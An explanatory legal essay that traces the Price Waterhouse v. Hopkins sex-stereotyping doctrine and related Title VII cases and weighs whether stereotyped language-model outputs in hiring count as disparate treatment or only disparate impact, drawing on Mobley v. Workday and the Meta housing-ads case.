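# Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins and Language Models: When Stereotyped Outputs Are Sex Discrimination

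## What Price Waterhouse decided, and the law around it

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) is the leading American decision on sex stereotyping at work. Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, sued after the firm put off making her a partner. Some of the partners had objected to her manner in terms they were unlikely to have used about a man. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Her case gave rise to the anti-stereotyping doctrine, which holds that an employer who acts on a stereotype about a person's sex acts because of that person's sex.

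The doctrine developed around decisions made by people, such as partners, supervisors and hiring managers. Employers now give some of the same work to software, including language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models pick up stereotypes from their training text. Suppose a model marks down a woman's application because her cover letter sounds pushy, or drafts her a reference that emphasizes her warmth when it would emphasize a man's results. Whether anyone has discriminated because of sex depends first on what the Court decided in 1989, which was more complicated than the case's reputation suggests.

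### The only woman among 88 candidates

Hopkins had worked for five years in the firm's Office of Government Services in Washington when the partners there proposed her for partnership in 1982. Seven of the firm's 662 partners were women, and she was the only woman among that year's 88 candidates. The firm admitted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and held 20, including Hopkins, for reconsideration the following year.

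Any partner at Price Waterhouse could submit written comments on any candidate for partnership, using a long or short form depending on how well they knew the candidate. An Admissions Committee reviewed the comments, interviewed the partners who had written them and made a recommendation to the Policy Board. The Board then decided whether to put the candidate to a vote of the whole partnership, put the candidacy on hold or reject it. Neither the committee nor the Board had to follow fixed guidelines, and the firm set no limit on the number of new partners. Of the 32 partners who commented on Hopkins, 13 supported her, 3 wanted her candidacy put on hold, 8 wanted it rejected, and 8 said they did not have an informed opinion.

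Hopkins had spent two years securing a State Department contract worth $25 million, and Judge Gesell, who tried the case, found that no other partnership candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. But both her supporters and her opponents said she was sometimes overly aggressive, harsh and impatient with staff. Partners had counselled her about this long before she came up for partnership, and Gesell found that the firm had not invented the complaint.

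But some of the partners' comments were about Hopkins's sex. One called her "macho," another suggested that she "overcompensated for being a woman," and a third advised "a course at charm school." When several partners criticised her swearing, a colleague suggested that they minded only because a lady was doing it. Thomas Beyer, the partner responsible for explaining the hold to her, told her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely," style her hair, and wear make-up and jewelry. In earlier years, one partner had said repeatedly that he could not consider any woman seriously for partnership. The firm did nothing to discourage him and recorded his vote with the others.

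Susan Fiske, a social psychologist who testified for Hopkins, pointed to both openly sexist remarks and harsh comments that did not mention sex, from partners who barely knew Hopkins. One of them had written that the staff universally disliked her. Fiske thought stereotyping was a likely source of such comments because Hopkins was the only woman in the pool and the criteria were subjective, but she admitted that she could not be certain about any single comment. Justice Kennedy objected in his dissent that a plaintiff who hired Fiske should have no trouble finding sex discrimination in any decision. Justice Brennan replied that her testimony was "merely icing on Hopkins' cake," since nobody needs training in psychology to recognize a stereotype in the advice about charm school.

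Gesell found that the firm was entitled to care about interpersonal skills and that the men it had admitted without them had other strengths that Hopkins lacked. He also found that some of the comments came from a narrow view of how women should behave, and that the firm had knowingly given those comments weight. Lawyers call this a mixed-motive case, because a legitimate reason and an illegitimate one both contributed to the decision. Before the year of waiting ended, two partners in Hopkins's office withdrew their support, the office told her that it would not propose her again, and she resigned. The Supreme Court considered only the earlier decision to hold her candidacy.

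### Assuming and insisting

Brennan wrote the lead opinion for himself and three other justices. It is called a plurality opinion because it announced the judgment without the support of a majority. In its best-known passage, Brennan wrote that an employer discriminates by gender if it thinks that a woman "cannot be aggressive, or that she must not be," and acts on that belief.

The belief that a woman cannot be aggressive is a descriptive stereotype, an assumption that a person has the traits people attribute to his or her sex. A manager acts on this kind of stereotype when he keeps a woman off a tough negotiation because he thinks women are soft. The belief that she must not be aggressive is a prescriptive stereotype, a demand that a person behave as his or her sex is expected to, with a penalty for not doing so. A manager who rates a woman lower for negotiating hard, when he would have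 praised a man for it, is enforcing that demand. Brennan ruled out both, writing that the law was past the day when an employer could evaluate people by "assuming or insisting that they matched the stereotype associated with their group."

Hopkins's case was mostly about an employer insisting that a woman match a stereotype. Nobody at Price Waterhouse doubted that she could be aggressive, but some of them were bothered by aggressiveness in a woman. Brennan suggested that if "a soft-hued suit or a new shade of lipstick" could correct an employee's interpersonal skills, the criticism was perhaps about her sex rather than those skills.

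The two kinds of stereotype together trap women when a job requires aggressiveness. A woman who is aggressive is penalized for being unfeminine, and one who is not fails to meet the job's requirements. An aggressive man gets the job. Brennan called the woman's position an "intolerable and impermissible catch 22" and held that Title VII protects her from it.

Estlund (2006), in *The Story of Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, distinguishes a narrow and a broad reading of the ruling. On the narrow reading, the wrong is the double bind itself, so the ruling helps women in jobs that men have traditionally held but does little for anyone who faces only half of the bind. On the broad reading, each half is unlawful by itself, and the ruling prohibits any employment decision tainted by assumptions about a group or by demands to conform to them. Lawyers for gay men and lesbians, "effeminate" men, "masculine"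 women, and transgender people spent a generation building on the broad reading. The distinction also matters for software, because a screening model might treat women as less technical without ever penalising a woman for being assertive. On the narrow reading, that would be only half of the bind and perhaps not a violation.

Brennan also wrote that stereotyped remarks at work do not automatically prove that sex played a part in a decision. The plaintiff must show that the employer actually relied on her sex. (Whether stereotyping is itself a wrong, or only good evidence of one, is still disputed.) Hopkins met this requirement by showing that the firm had invited comments about her, some of them came from stereotypes, the Policy Board relied heavily on the comments, and the firm never disowned the stereotyped ones. Price Waterhouse objected that many of the suspect remarks came from her supporters.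 Brennan rejected this objection because a negative remark in a favourable review can still lower the reader's opinion of the candidate.

### How the votes added up

The justices argued mostly about causation, though people remember the case for its passage on stereotyping. An example can show the difference between the two causation standards they debated.

Suppose a manager ranks the applicants for a job, moves the only woman down five places because he doubts women's stamina, and interviews the top ten. If she would otherwise have ranked eighth, she drops to thirteenth and misses the interview. Her sex is then a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the outcome would have been different. If she would otherwise have ranked fortieth, she drops to forty-fifth. Her sex is still a motivating factor, because it played a part in the manager's decision, but it is not a but-for cause, because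 she would not have been interviewed anyway.

Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall, Blackmun and Stevens, rejected the view that "because of" in the statute means but-for causation. The plaintiff had only to prove that sex played a motivating part in the decision, meaning that an employer answering truthfully would have listed it among the reasons. The burden then shifted to the employer, who could avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

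Two more justices agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Justice White wanted the plaintiff to show that the unlawful motive was a "substantial" factor. He also thought an employer's own credible testimony could carry its burden, whereas Brennan expected objective evidence in most cases. Justice O'Connor set a stricter test. She wrote that "because of" does mean but-for cause, and that the burden should move to the employer only where a plaintiff has direct evidence that the decision-makers relied substantially on a forbidden criterion. Stray remarks would not be enough, nor would comments from people outside the decision, or testimony like Fiske's standing alone. She thought Hopkins had met even this test. She wrote that it was as if Hopkins had sat in the hall outside the meeting, heard partners make sexist remarks on their way in, and then learned from one of them on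 the way out that her sex was a major reason for the result.

Kennedy dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia. They would have left the burden of proof on the plaintiff throughout. Hopkins would then have lost, because Gesell had said he could not find that she would have made partner in an untainted process. Kennedy also accused the plurality of contradicting itself. Brennan had written that a decision is "because of" sex whenever sex is among the reasons, even if the outcome would have been the same without it, but a few lines later he excused an employer who proved that the outcome would have been the same. Brennan argued by analogy that if two forces push an object and either alone would have moved it, it would be absurd to conclude that neither was a cause. Kennedy replied, and his logic seems right, that this is exactly the situation in which the employer avoids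 liability under the plurality's own rule.

The judgment was therefore six to three, on a fairly narrow point. Six justices agreed that the burden of proof moves to the employer in a case like Hopkins's, and that the employer need only show that its version is more likely than not. The courts below had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, so the Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back. (Gesell ruled for Hopkins again in 1990 and ordered the firm to make her a partner.)

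Only four justices signed the passage about assuming and insisting, but the idea had wider support. In separate opinions, O'Connor treated Hopkins's failure to conform to the partners' stereotypes as the forbidden criterion, and White accepted the finding that an unlawful motive had been a substantial factor. Even Kennedy, in dissent, agreed that a decision-maker's use of stereotypes is "quite relevant" to intent.

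### What Congress changed in 1991

Congress replaced the compromise on mixed motives two years later, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The new rule appears in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute. A plaintiff establishes an unlawful practice by demonstrating that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor," even though other factors also motivated the employer.

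An employer can still try to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. That proof defeated the claim under the 1989 decision, but under the 1991 amendment it only limits the remedies, and the employer has still broken the law. The court may declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop it, and award attorney's fees for that part of the case. It may not award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate, promote or pay the plaintiff.

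Before the amendment, an employer who could prove that the applicant in fortieth place would have ranked there anyway had not violated Title VII and owed her nothing. Now she wins a judgment that the practice violated Title VII, her lawyer's fees, and possibly an order ending the practice, but not the job or any money for losing it. The applicant who would have ranked eighth can seek all of these remedies, including the job and the money. In substance, Congress adopted the position that Hopkins had argued unsuccessfully in the Supreme Court. It also resolved the contradiction Kennedy had pointed out, though not in the way he wanted.

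In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in mixed-motive cases do not need the direct evidence O'Connor had called for and may rely on circumstantial evidence. The EEOC then withdrew the part of its guidance that had required direct evidence in those cases. In *Nassar* (2013), the Court required but-for causation when employees claim retaliation for complaining of discrimination, but left the easier motivating-factor test in place for claims of discrimination itself.

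So the part of *Price Waterhouse* that divided the justices is now mostly of historical interest. Estlund makes the same point, and argues that the decision still matters for its guidance on which motives are discriminatory.

### Treatment and impact

Hopkins brought a disparate treatment claim. Disparate treatment, which courts often call intentional discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as sex. In the simplest case, an employer rejects a woman for a warehouse job because he wants a man for it.

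Title VII also reaches employers who had no such purpose. Disparate impact occurs when a facially neutral rule harms a protected group and business necessity does not justify the rule. A minimum height for that same warehouse job is an example if it excludes far more women than men and short people can do the work. The applicant does not have to show that anyone meant to keep women out.

The order of proof in an impact case differs from that in Hopkins's. The plaintiff must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the plaintiff may still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

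The type of claim a plaintiff can bring affects both the employer's defences and the damages available. Congress wrote into the statute that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. The 1991 Act also allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, with caps that rise with the size of the employer. An employer whose software ranks women lower would much rather face a disparate impact claim, because it can then argue that the software predicts performance well enough to justify the disparity.

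### How a language model acquires a stereotype

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a developer tunes to predict text. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After trillions of words, the predictions follow the habits of the people who wrote them. If writers follow "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he," training favours "she" because that improves the model's predictions. If reviewers have called assertive women abrasive and assertive men decisive, training also builds in that pattern. It ties these associations to first names, women's colleges and career gaps, which carry information about sex without stating it. No programmer writes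 the stereotype as a rule, so it can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, which can discourage openly sexist replies without necessarily removing the underlying associations.

Those associations can affect a decision, as when an employer asks the model to score, rank or reject résumés and a woman's first name changes the result. They can also affect text, as when the wording of a reference letter, a performance review or advice on what salary to request changes with the sex of the person concerned. Nobody has lost a job when the model writes a lukewarm letter, but somebody may read it and act on it. Price Waterhouse's process included both text and a decision. The partners wrote comments, the Policy Board put Hopkins's candidacy on hold, and she won by connecting the two. A model could be used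 at either stage, to draft comments for a human board or to produce a ranking from comments that humans wrote.

### Has a court applied the doctrine to a model?

Apparently no court has yet applied *Price Waterhouse* to a language model. The lawsuit to watch is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing Workday, which sells human resources software to employers, in federal court in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as the first proposed class action to broadly challenge the algorithms in AI screening software. The suit began in 2023, and its rulings so far, as lawyers and reporters describe them, have had little to do with stereotypes.

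Early in the case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the disparate treatment claims, which alleged intentional discrimination by race and age. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she did so because Derek Mobley, the original plaintiff, had not alleged specific facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Lin left Mobley free to ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerged in discovery, when the parties must hand over documents. The disparate impact claims went forward.

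The plaintiffs did not ask to add claims of sex discrimination under Title VII until November 2025, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In June 2026 Lin let most of the recent amendments stand, and Claims Journal lists women among the groups Workday allegedly discriminated against. Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim under the federal disability statute that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits.

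None of this tests the rule from *Price Waterhouse*. A plaintiff can allege that software screened out women without alleging that it did so by assuming or insisting that women match a stereotype, and a court that lets a claim proceed has not found that the claim is true. Courts may also have few chances to test the rule soon. Claims Journal reports little litigation so far over employers' use of these tools, and the experts it cites suspect that many applicants do not know when an employer has used AI to evaluate them. Hopkins, by contrast, had the partners' written comments and Beyer's advice about jewelry as evidence.

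## The case that a stereotyping model discriminates because of sex

In "Antidiscriminatory Algorithms" (*Alabama Law Review*, vol. 70, 2018), the law professor Stephanie Bornstein argues that an algorithm built on stereotyped data can carry the stereotype into a hiring decision, and that an employer who relies on it may then be liable for disparate treatment. She disputes an assumption in much of the early legal writing on hiring algorithms, that an algorithm treats nobody differently because it applies one formula to everyone. Under that assumption, an applicant whom the software ranks low can bring only a disparate impact claim.

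Suppose an employer trains a screening program on ten years of supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors tended to rate assertive women poorly, calling them abrasive. The program will learn that assertive women get poor ratings and will rank assertive female applicants low. It applies the same formula to every applicant, just as Price Waterhouse put every candidate through the same procedure. That did not protect the firm, because its procedure gave weight to stereotypes.

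The example involves a simple scoring program, but the argument carries over to language models. Together with the court decisions that support it, it has five premises:

1. An employer who treats a person worse because of a generalization about that person's sex treats the person worse because of sex, even if the generalization is true of the group.
2. A language model that has learned such generalizations applies them to individuals, so its output about a person can change when only the person's sex changes.
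3. If the employer would have decided differently about a person of the other sex, then sex caused the decision, however men and women fared as groups.
4. The employer need not be hostile to either sex, or know that sex affected the result.
5. An employer who decides by a model's output has acted on whatever shaped that output.

If all five premises hold, an employer who rejects a woman based on a stereotyped score has committed disparate treatment. The second premise is factual. Researchers can test it by running the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, and it may hold for some models but not others. The other four are legal claims, and the last is harder to establish when the employer bought the tool from a vendor, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

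### Why Bornstein turned to stereotyping

In *Unifying Antidiscrimination Law Through Stereotype Theory*, Bornstein (2016) had already looked for a legal theory suited to discrimination that nobody states openly. By the mid-1990s, she writes, bias at work had become less explicit, and lawyers had responded with two theories. One used disparate impact law to challenge workplace rules that looked neutral. The other held employers liable for decisions influenced by implicit bias, which decision-makers don't notice in themselves.

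The Supreme Court then weakened both. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it held that an employer who abandons a practice because of its effect on one group risks liability for intentional discrimination against the people the practice favoured. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it restricted the kind of expert testimony Susan Fiske had given for Hopkins.

Claims about sex stereotypes did better in the same years, especially claims by transgender employees and people with family caregiving duties. In *Glenn v. Brumby* (2011), for example, a federal appeals court relied on *Price Waterhouse* in ruling for a transgender woman whom the Georgia legislature's legal office had fired after she said she was transitioning. (She sued under the Constitution, not Title VII.) Bornstein counts a case as a success if the plaintiff defeats a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. That is a modest standard,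 but few of these cases reach a jury, and a plaintiff who gets past those motions can often settle.

Bornstein proposed that courts look for stereotyping in every Title VII case, including those about race and national origin. She thought this would help plaintiffs who could not point to a better-treated colleague, or whose evidence a judge might dismiss as stray remarks. She also thought evidence of stereotyping could "smoke out" intent in cases that plaintiffs would otherwise bring as disparate impact claims. In her article on algorithms, she similarly finds disparate treatment where other scholars had seen only disparate impact.

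She admits that most of the successes came in suits by individuals, while the Court's restrictions came in cases seeking relief for a whole class. Software may make class cases easier, because an employer that runs every application through one model gives its decisions a common reason. The women who sued Wal-Mart could not show a common reason behind a huge number of separate decisions by local managers.

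### A true average is no defence

The rule against assuming that people match a stereotype predates Brennan's opinion. In the passage on assuming and insisting, he quoted *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a pension case. *Manhart* matters a great deal for software because the generalization in that case was correct.

The Department paid the same monthly pension to men and women who retired at the same age with the same seniority and salary. Women live longer than men on average, so the average woman would collect more payments. The Department therefore deducted almost 15 percent more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's.

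Both sides accepted the figures on life expectancy, but Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, held that the plan still violated Title VII. The statute protects the "individual," and many women die younger than the average man. These women paid the higher contribution throughout their careers but never received the extra years of pension. The Department was not entitled to charge all women more just because nobody could tell in advance which ones would die early. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" is an insufficient reason to disqualify someone it does not fit.

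The Department argued that it distinguished between employees by longevity, not sex. Stevens replied that many things affect how long a person lives, and the Department had considered only sex. The Department also argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidize women's pensions. Stevens pointed out that insurance always works this way, since healthy people subsidize sick ones and nobody regards that as discrimination.

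A language model that scores people has much the same problem. Suppose women in some line of work have left their jobs after four years on average, and men after five. An employer asks a model to rate how likely each applicant is to stay, and the model rates Anna below Andrew although their files are otherwise identical. Anna would have stayed for ten years. The employer can say that the model is right about women on average and that its ratings are more accurate for taking sex into account, just as the Department could have said about its mortality tables.

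*Manhart* does not forbid all prediction from group patterns, which would rule out every hiring test. An employer may prefer graduates because they do better on average, even though some do badly, but it may not treat the groups named in Title VII this way. The case also doesn't cover every rule that happens to hurt women. If a model deducts the same number of points from men and women for a two-year career gap, a woman who loses the job has to argue disparate impact. And the Department knew each employee's sex and openly set contributions by it, whereas a model may infer sex from a first name. Those who hold Bornstein's view have to show that this last difference doesn't matter.

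The stereotype in *Manhart* was descriptive. Herz writes in *Price's Progress* that before Hopkins's case, lawyers thought Title VII covered only descriptive stereotypes, and calls its extension to prescriptive ones revolutionary. Together, the two cases cover both an applicant whom a model underrates because women are supposedly less technical and an applicant whom it marks down for sounding too forceful for a woman.

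### Change the person's sex and see what happens

The argument's test for causation comes from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court decided his case together with those of Donald Zarda, a gay skydiving instructor, and Aimee Stephens, a transgender woman who worked at a funeral home. It held 6–3 that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

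Justice Gorsuch reached this result without relying on the idea of stereotyping. He wrote that the test for a but-for cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." He imagined two employees, both attracted to men, who are alike except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires the man for that attraction but accepts it in the woman, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. His attraction to men is also a cause, but an event can have several but-for causes, and the employer is liable if sex is one of them.

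Gorsuch's test suits software unusually well, at least if the investigator has access to the version of the model that the employer used. The investigator can come close to carrying out the test by changing the name and pronouns in a file, running it again and comparing the scores. With human decision-makers the test is a thought experiment, because no one can rerun the partners' 1982 decision with Hopkins as a man.

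The employers also argued that a company could refuse to hire gay or transgender applicants without ever learning whether an applicant was a man or a woman. Gorsuch responded with a hypothetical application form that has a single box to tick for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even if it deliberately avoids learning which description fits. So an employer that hides names from its recruiters is not necessarily safe if the software they use still responds to sex. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the employer in the hypothetical wrote the rule itself.

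Bostock's employer might have said that it treated men and women equally, because it would have fired a lesbian too. Gorsuch answered with another pair of hypothetical employees, Hannah, who is fired for being insufficiently feminine, and Bob, who is fired for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has treated women and men about the same as groups, but Title VII protects individuals, and Hannah and Bob each lost a job partly because of sex. Gorsuch wrote that firing both doubles the employer's liability.

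People often check software for discrimination by comparing totals for each group. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job. The model rejects ten women whose cover letters sound pushy, but would have passed the same letters from men. It also rejects ten men whose letters sound timid, but would have passed the same letters from women. Otherwise it treats everyone alike, and the same proportion of each sex gets through. An auditor who compared pass rates would find no difference, and a plaintiff would struggle to bring a disparate impact claim, which starts from a difference between groups. Under *Bostock*, however, these twenty applicants have a complaint of disparate treatment. Applying *Price Waterhouse* to models is most useful in cases like this, which disparate impact law could easily miss.

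### Neither hostility nor awareness

A model has no motive to harm women, and the employer who installs it may sincerely want to hire more of them. The main authority for the rule that good intentions are no defence is *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). Johnson Controls made batteries, which exposed its workers to lead, and lead can harm a fetus. After eight employees with high blood lead levels became pregnant, the company barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. One plaintiff, Mary Craig, had chosen sterilization to keep her job. Another, Donald Penney, had asked for leave to lower his lead level before becoming a father, and the company had refused.

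The appeals court treated the policy as neutral because the company meant to protect children, and let it stand as a business necessity. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Blackmun wrote that "the absence of a malevolent motive" does not turn a policy that discriminates on its face into a neutral one. The policy sorted workers by sex and fertility, and did not cover the risk that lead posed to the children of men like Penney. It was therefore disparate treatment, and the company needed the much narrower defence that sex was a "bona fide occupational qualification," meaning that the job required a worker of one sex. That defence failed because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone.

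Johnson Controls had no ill will, but it knew it was sorting workers by sex. So did the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. (In *Manhart* the Court held the Department's pension plan illegal but declined to order refunds, partly because careful pension administrators could have thought the practice lawful.) An employer using a language model, by contrast, may not know that sex is affecting the scores.

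For that situation the argument needs a theory of unconscious stereotyping. The legal scholar Martha Chamallas offers one in her rewritten *Price Waterhouse* opinion, published in *Feminist Judgments* (2016), a collection in which scholars redraft Supreme Court decisions. Chamallas would count stereotyping as disparate treatment even when the decision-maker is unaware of it. A partner who finds Hopkins harsh, but would have found a man with the same manner tough-minded, may honestly believe he is judging her interpersonal skills. He has still held her to a different standard because she is a woman, and she has lost the partnership. Chamallas's opinion has no legal force, but it fits the way most bias probably works. An early abstract of Bornstein's *Dismantling Structural Discrimination Using Stereotype Theory* (2015) attributed most workplace discrimination to an accumulation of subtle biases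 rather than open hostility.

Hopkins's case also provides some support for this argument. Judge Gesell allowed that individual partners might have stereotyped her unconsciously, but he found against the firm because it had consciously maintained a system that gave weight to their written comments. On his reasoning, a court could find intent without looking for it inside a model, by asking whether the employer deliberately kept using a system that it knew, or had good reason to know, was passing stereotypes along.

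### The government's case against Meta

The federal government made a similar argument about an algorithm in *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In its *Complaint* (2022), the U.S. Department of Justice accused Meta, which owns Facebook, of discriminating by sex, race and other traits in deciding who saw housing advertisements. The suit relied on the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing much as Title VII does in employment. In its press release, *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the department called the suit its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under that Act.

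Existing legal theories covered some of the allegations. Until 2019, an advertiser with a home to rent could use a button to exclude all women or all men from the audience. A tool called Lookalike Audience raised a harder question. An advertiser supplied a list of people, such as its best customers, and an algorithm looked for other Facebook users who resembled them. The algorithm at first used sex as an input, but in 2019 Facebook settled an earlier lawsuit by agreeing to stop using it for advertisements about housing, credit and jobs.

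Removing sex from the inputs made surprisingly little difference. When testers supplied a list of only men, the old version delivered the advertisement to an audience that was 99 percent male, and the new version delivered it to one that was still more than 95 percent male. The government argued that this happened because sex remained encoded in the rest of Facebook's data about its users. It alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged as early as 2018 that removing protected traits from the inputs would not be enough. An all-male list is an extreme test, but the result is strong evidence that software can treat people differently by sex even when sex is not among its inputs.

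The government also challenged the algorithms that predicted which users would respond to an advertisement. It placed more than 150 advertisements for houses in two neighbouring New York towns, one more than 60 percent Black and the other more than 90 percent white. The audience contained equal numbers of Black and white users, matched on income, sex and age. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook disproportionately showed white users the homes in the white town and Black users the homes in the Black town. Further tests indicated that users' stated preferences between the towns did not fully explain this. If the government was right, the algorithms used a group's habits to predict what an individual would want, which is close to what *Manhart* forbids.

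The government alleged that Facebook had discriminated intentionally, a claim that did not depend on showing that anyone there disliked women or Black people. According to the complaint, Facebook had given its algorithms data that revealed users' protected traits and had done nothing technical to stop the algorithms from relying on them. It had trained the algorithms partly on clicks from the years when advertisers could exclude whole groups, whose members could not click on advertisements they never saw, and it had not corrected the results. The government accused Facebook of "deliberate indifference" and alleged that the company itself had recognized in 2018 that its delivery algorithms involved disparate treatment. The government also pleaded disparate impact, so it could have won without proving intentional discrimination.

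No court decided whether the theory was sound. The two sides filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) on the same day as the complaint. Meta denied all wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054. It also agreed to stop offering the lookalike tool for housing advertisements and to build a system that would bring each advertisement's audience closer to the population eligible to see it. If the parties had not agreed on targets for that system, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and the litigation could have resumed, but the department's web page about the case records that they did agree. The case is not a precedent, but it shows that government lawyers were willing to plead intentional discrimination by algorithm.

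### Whose intent?

The premise most open to attack is that the employer need not know that sex affected the result. Even *Bostock*, the most helpful modern case for this side, describes the violator as an employer who "intentionally treats a person worse because of sex." The employers in Gorsuch's opinion knew what they were doing, whatever they called it. Brennan's test in *Price Waterhouse* is also a problem, because it depends on the reasons an employer would give if it answered truthfully at the moment of decision. An employer who relied on a model could truthfully answer that the applicant's score was low.

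It is also hard to say whose intention a court should examine. A chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, lists the people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who build and test the system, and the people who use it. The chapter discusses constitutional equal protection claims, but the same problem arises in disparate treatment claims under Title VII. Meta designed its algorithms and chose their data. An employer that rents a language model has usually done neither, so the government's theory would fit that employer less well.

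An employer's knowledge of a model's bias may not be enough to show intent either. The chapter discusses a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon built but did not use, after discovering in 2015 that it penalized women. If Amazon had used it and an employee had noticed that it was selecting more men, the inadvertent bias would still not count as intentional discrimination under the Constitution, according to the chapter, because the Supreme Court does not treat known effects as intent.

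Bornstein's side has a fairly good reply to this. An employer who has seen the same résumé score lower under a woman's name knows that the tool treats women worse for being women, whereas one who has noticed only that the tool selects more men has seen a difference in results that might have an innocent cause. If the first employer keeps using the tool, it looks much like Price Waterhouse, which kept counting comments it had good reason to distrust. But this reply works only against employers who have seen such a test, or perhaps have deliberately avoided one. An employer who never suspected anything is much harder to hold liable, as the early dismissal of the disparate treatment claims in *Mobley* suggests.

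## The case that only disparate impact law reaches a model

Those who think Bornstein is wrong treat the employer who never suspected anything as the normal case. A hiring manager might license a language model from a vendor and ask it to rank applicants, with no idea that it marks down assertive women. If she found out, she would be embarrassed and would probably stop using it. On this view, she has used a tool with unequal results, which Title VII addresses through disparate impact, but she has not treated any woman worse because of sex.

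The argument starts from the premise that disparate treatment liability depends on why someone made a decision. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that "proof of discriminatory motive is critical" in such cases. A language model has no motive in the sense the Court meant, and it isn't the defendant. The motive of the people at the defendant company was to fill the job. The prejudice came from people who had never heard of the applicant and who wrote the text the model was trained on.

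The statute's structure also supports this side. It provides different damages and defences for the two kinds of claim, which makes sense if Congress thought an employer who sorts people by sex was more to blame than one whose methods happen to hurt women. Treating the unsuspecting manager as an intentional discriminator would expose her company to damages and take away its best defence.

### Where the argument came from

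Barocas and Selbst (2016) gave the argument its standard form in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Their subject was data mining, which means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something, such as who will do well in a job. They argued that when data mining discriminates, the discrimination is almost always an unintended by-product, and that without demonstrable intent to discriminate, the victims' best hope is disparate impact law.

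Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, two of the scholars most associated with the view that only disparate impact law reaches an algorithm, doubted that even disparate impact law would. An employer can justify a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictors. "Big Data's Disparate Impact" concludes that unless someone can show that the correlations are spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of data mining, even where the correlations reflect old prejudice.

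James Grimmelmann, who reviewed their article for the online journal Jotwell, singled out the example of a program that a British medical school built to sort applicants by imitating its staff's past decisions, which had been racist and sexist. According to one account, the program added no prejudice of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system." Grimmelmann remarked that if "the computer did it," it is hard to explain under Title VII who has done anything wrong by relying on the result.

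This is very close to Bornstein's case of the supervisors who rated assertive women poorly. She sees one prejudice passing through a program into new decisions, while her opponents see prejudice in one group of people and a decision by another group who may not have shared it. The medical school is a poor example for her opponents because it was responsible for both sets of decisions. An employer who rents a language model is a better example, because the habits it inherits come from millions of strangers.

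The law professor Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, distinguished four kinds of harm that hiring algorithms can do. An employer might knowingly use a model that disfavours women and hide behind its scores. This is ordinary disparate treatment, although it may be hard to prove. The other three kinds require no intent or even awareness:

- The records about a person may contain errors, which are more common for people who have changed their names, most of them women.
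- A badly built model may be systematically wrong about a group.
- An accurate model may rely on real differences that put a group at a disadvantage, and whether that is fair depends on what the differences are.

Kim's account of the badly built model also raises a problem for the change-one-thing test in *Bostock*. Suppose an employer uses such a model to fill 100 jobs from 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are Black, and the model picks five Black applicants. At an equal rate it would have picked about 20, so about 15 Black applicants lost jobs. Nobody can say which of the 195 rejected Black applicants they were, because developers could repair the model in many ways and each repaired version would pick different people. Kim suggests that each applicant lost some probability of selection rather than a job.

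That is a good reason to treat the harm as one to a group, as disparate impact law does. It is less persuasive when changing the name on a single résumé changes the score. We can then identify a particular woman whom the model would have scored higher as a man, without having to imagine a repaired model.

### A model that never sees sex

A cautious employer might therefore delete names and pronouns before the model scores the applications. This may help the employer in court more than it helps women. A résumé contains other proxies for sex, such as a women's college, a women's rugby team or a career gap. A model trained on biased ratings can learn to mark down enough of these to produce nearly the same ranking. If an investigator then changes Anna to Andrew, the score will stay the same, because the model never received the name. The investigator could also change the college and the rugby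 team, but the two files would then describe people with different histories, and the employer would say that those histories explained any difference in scores.

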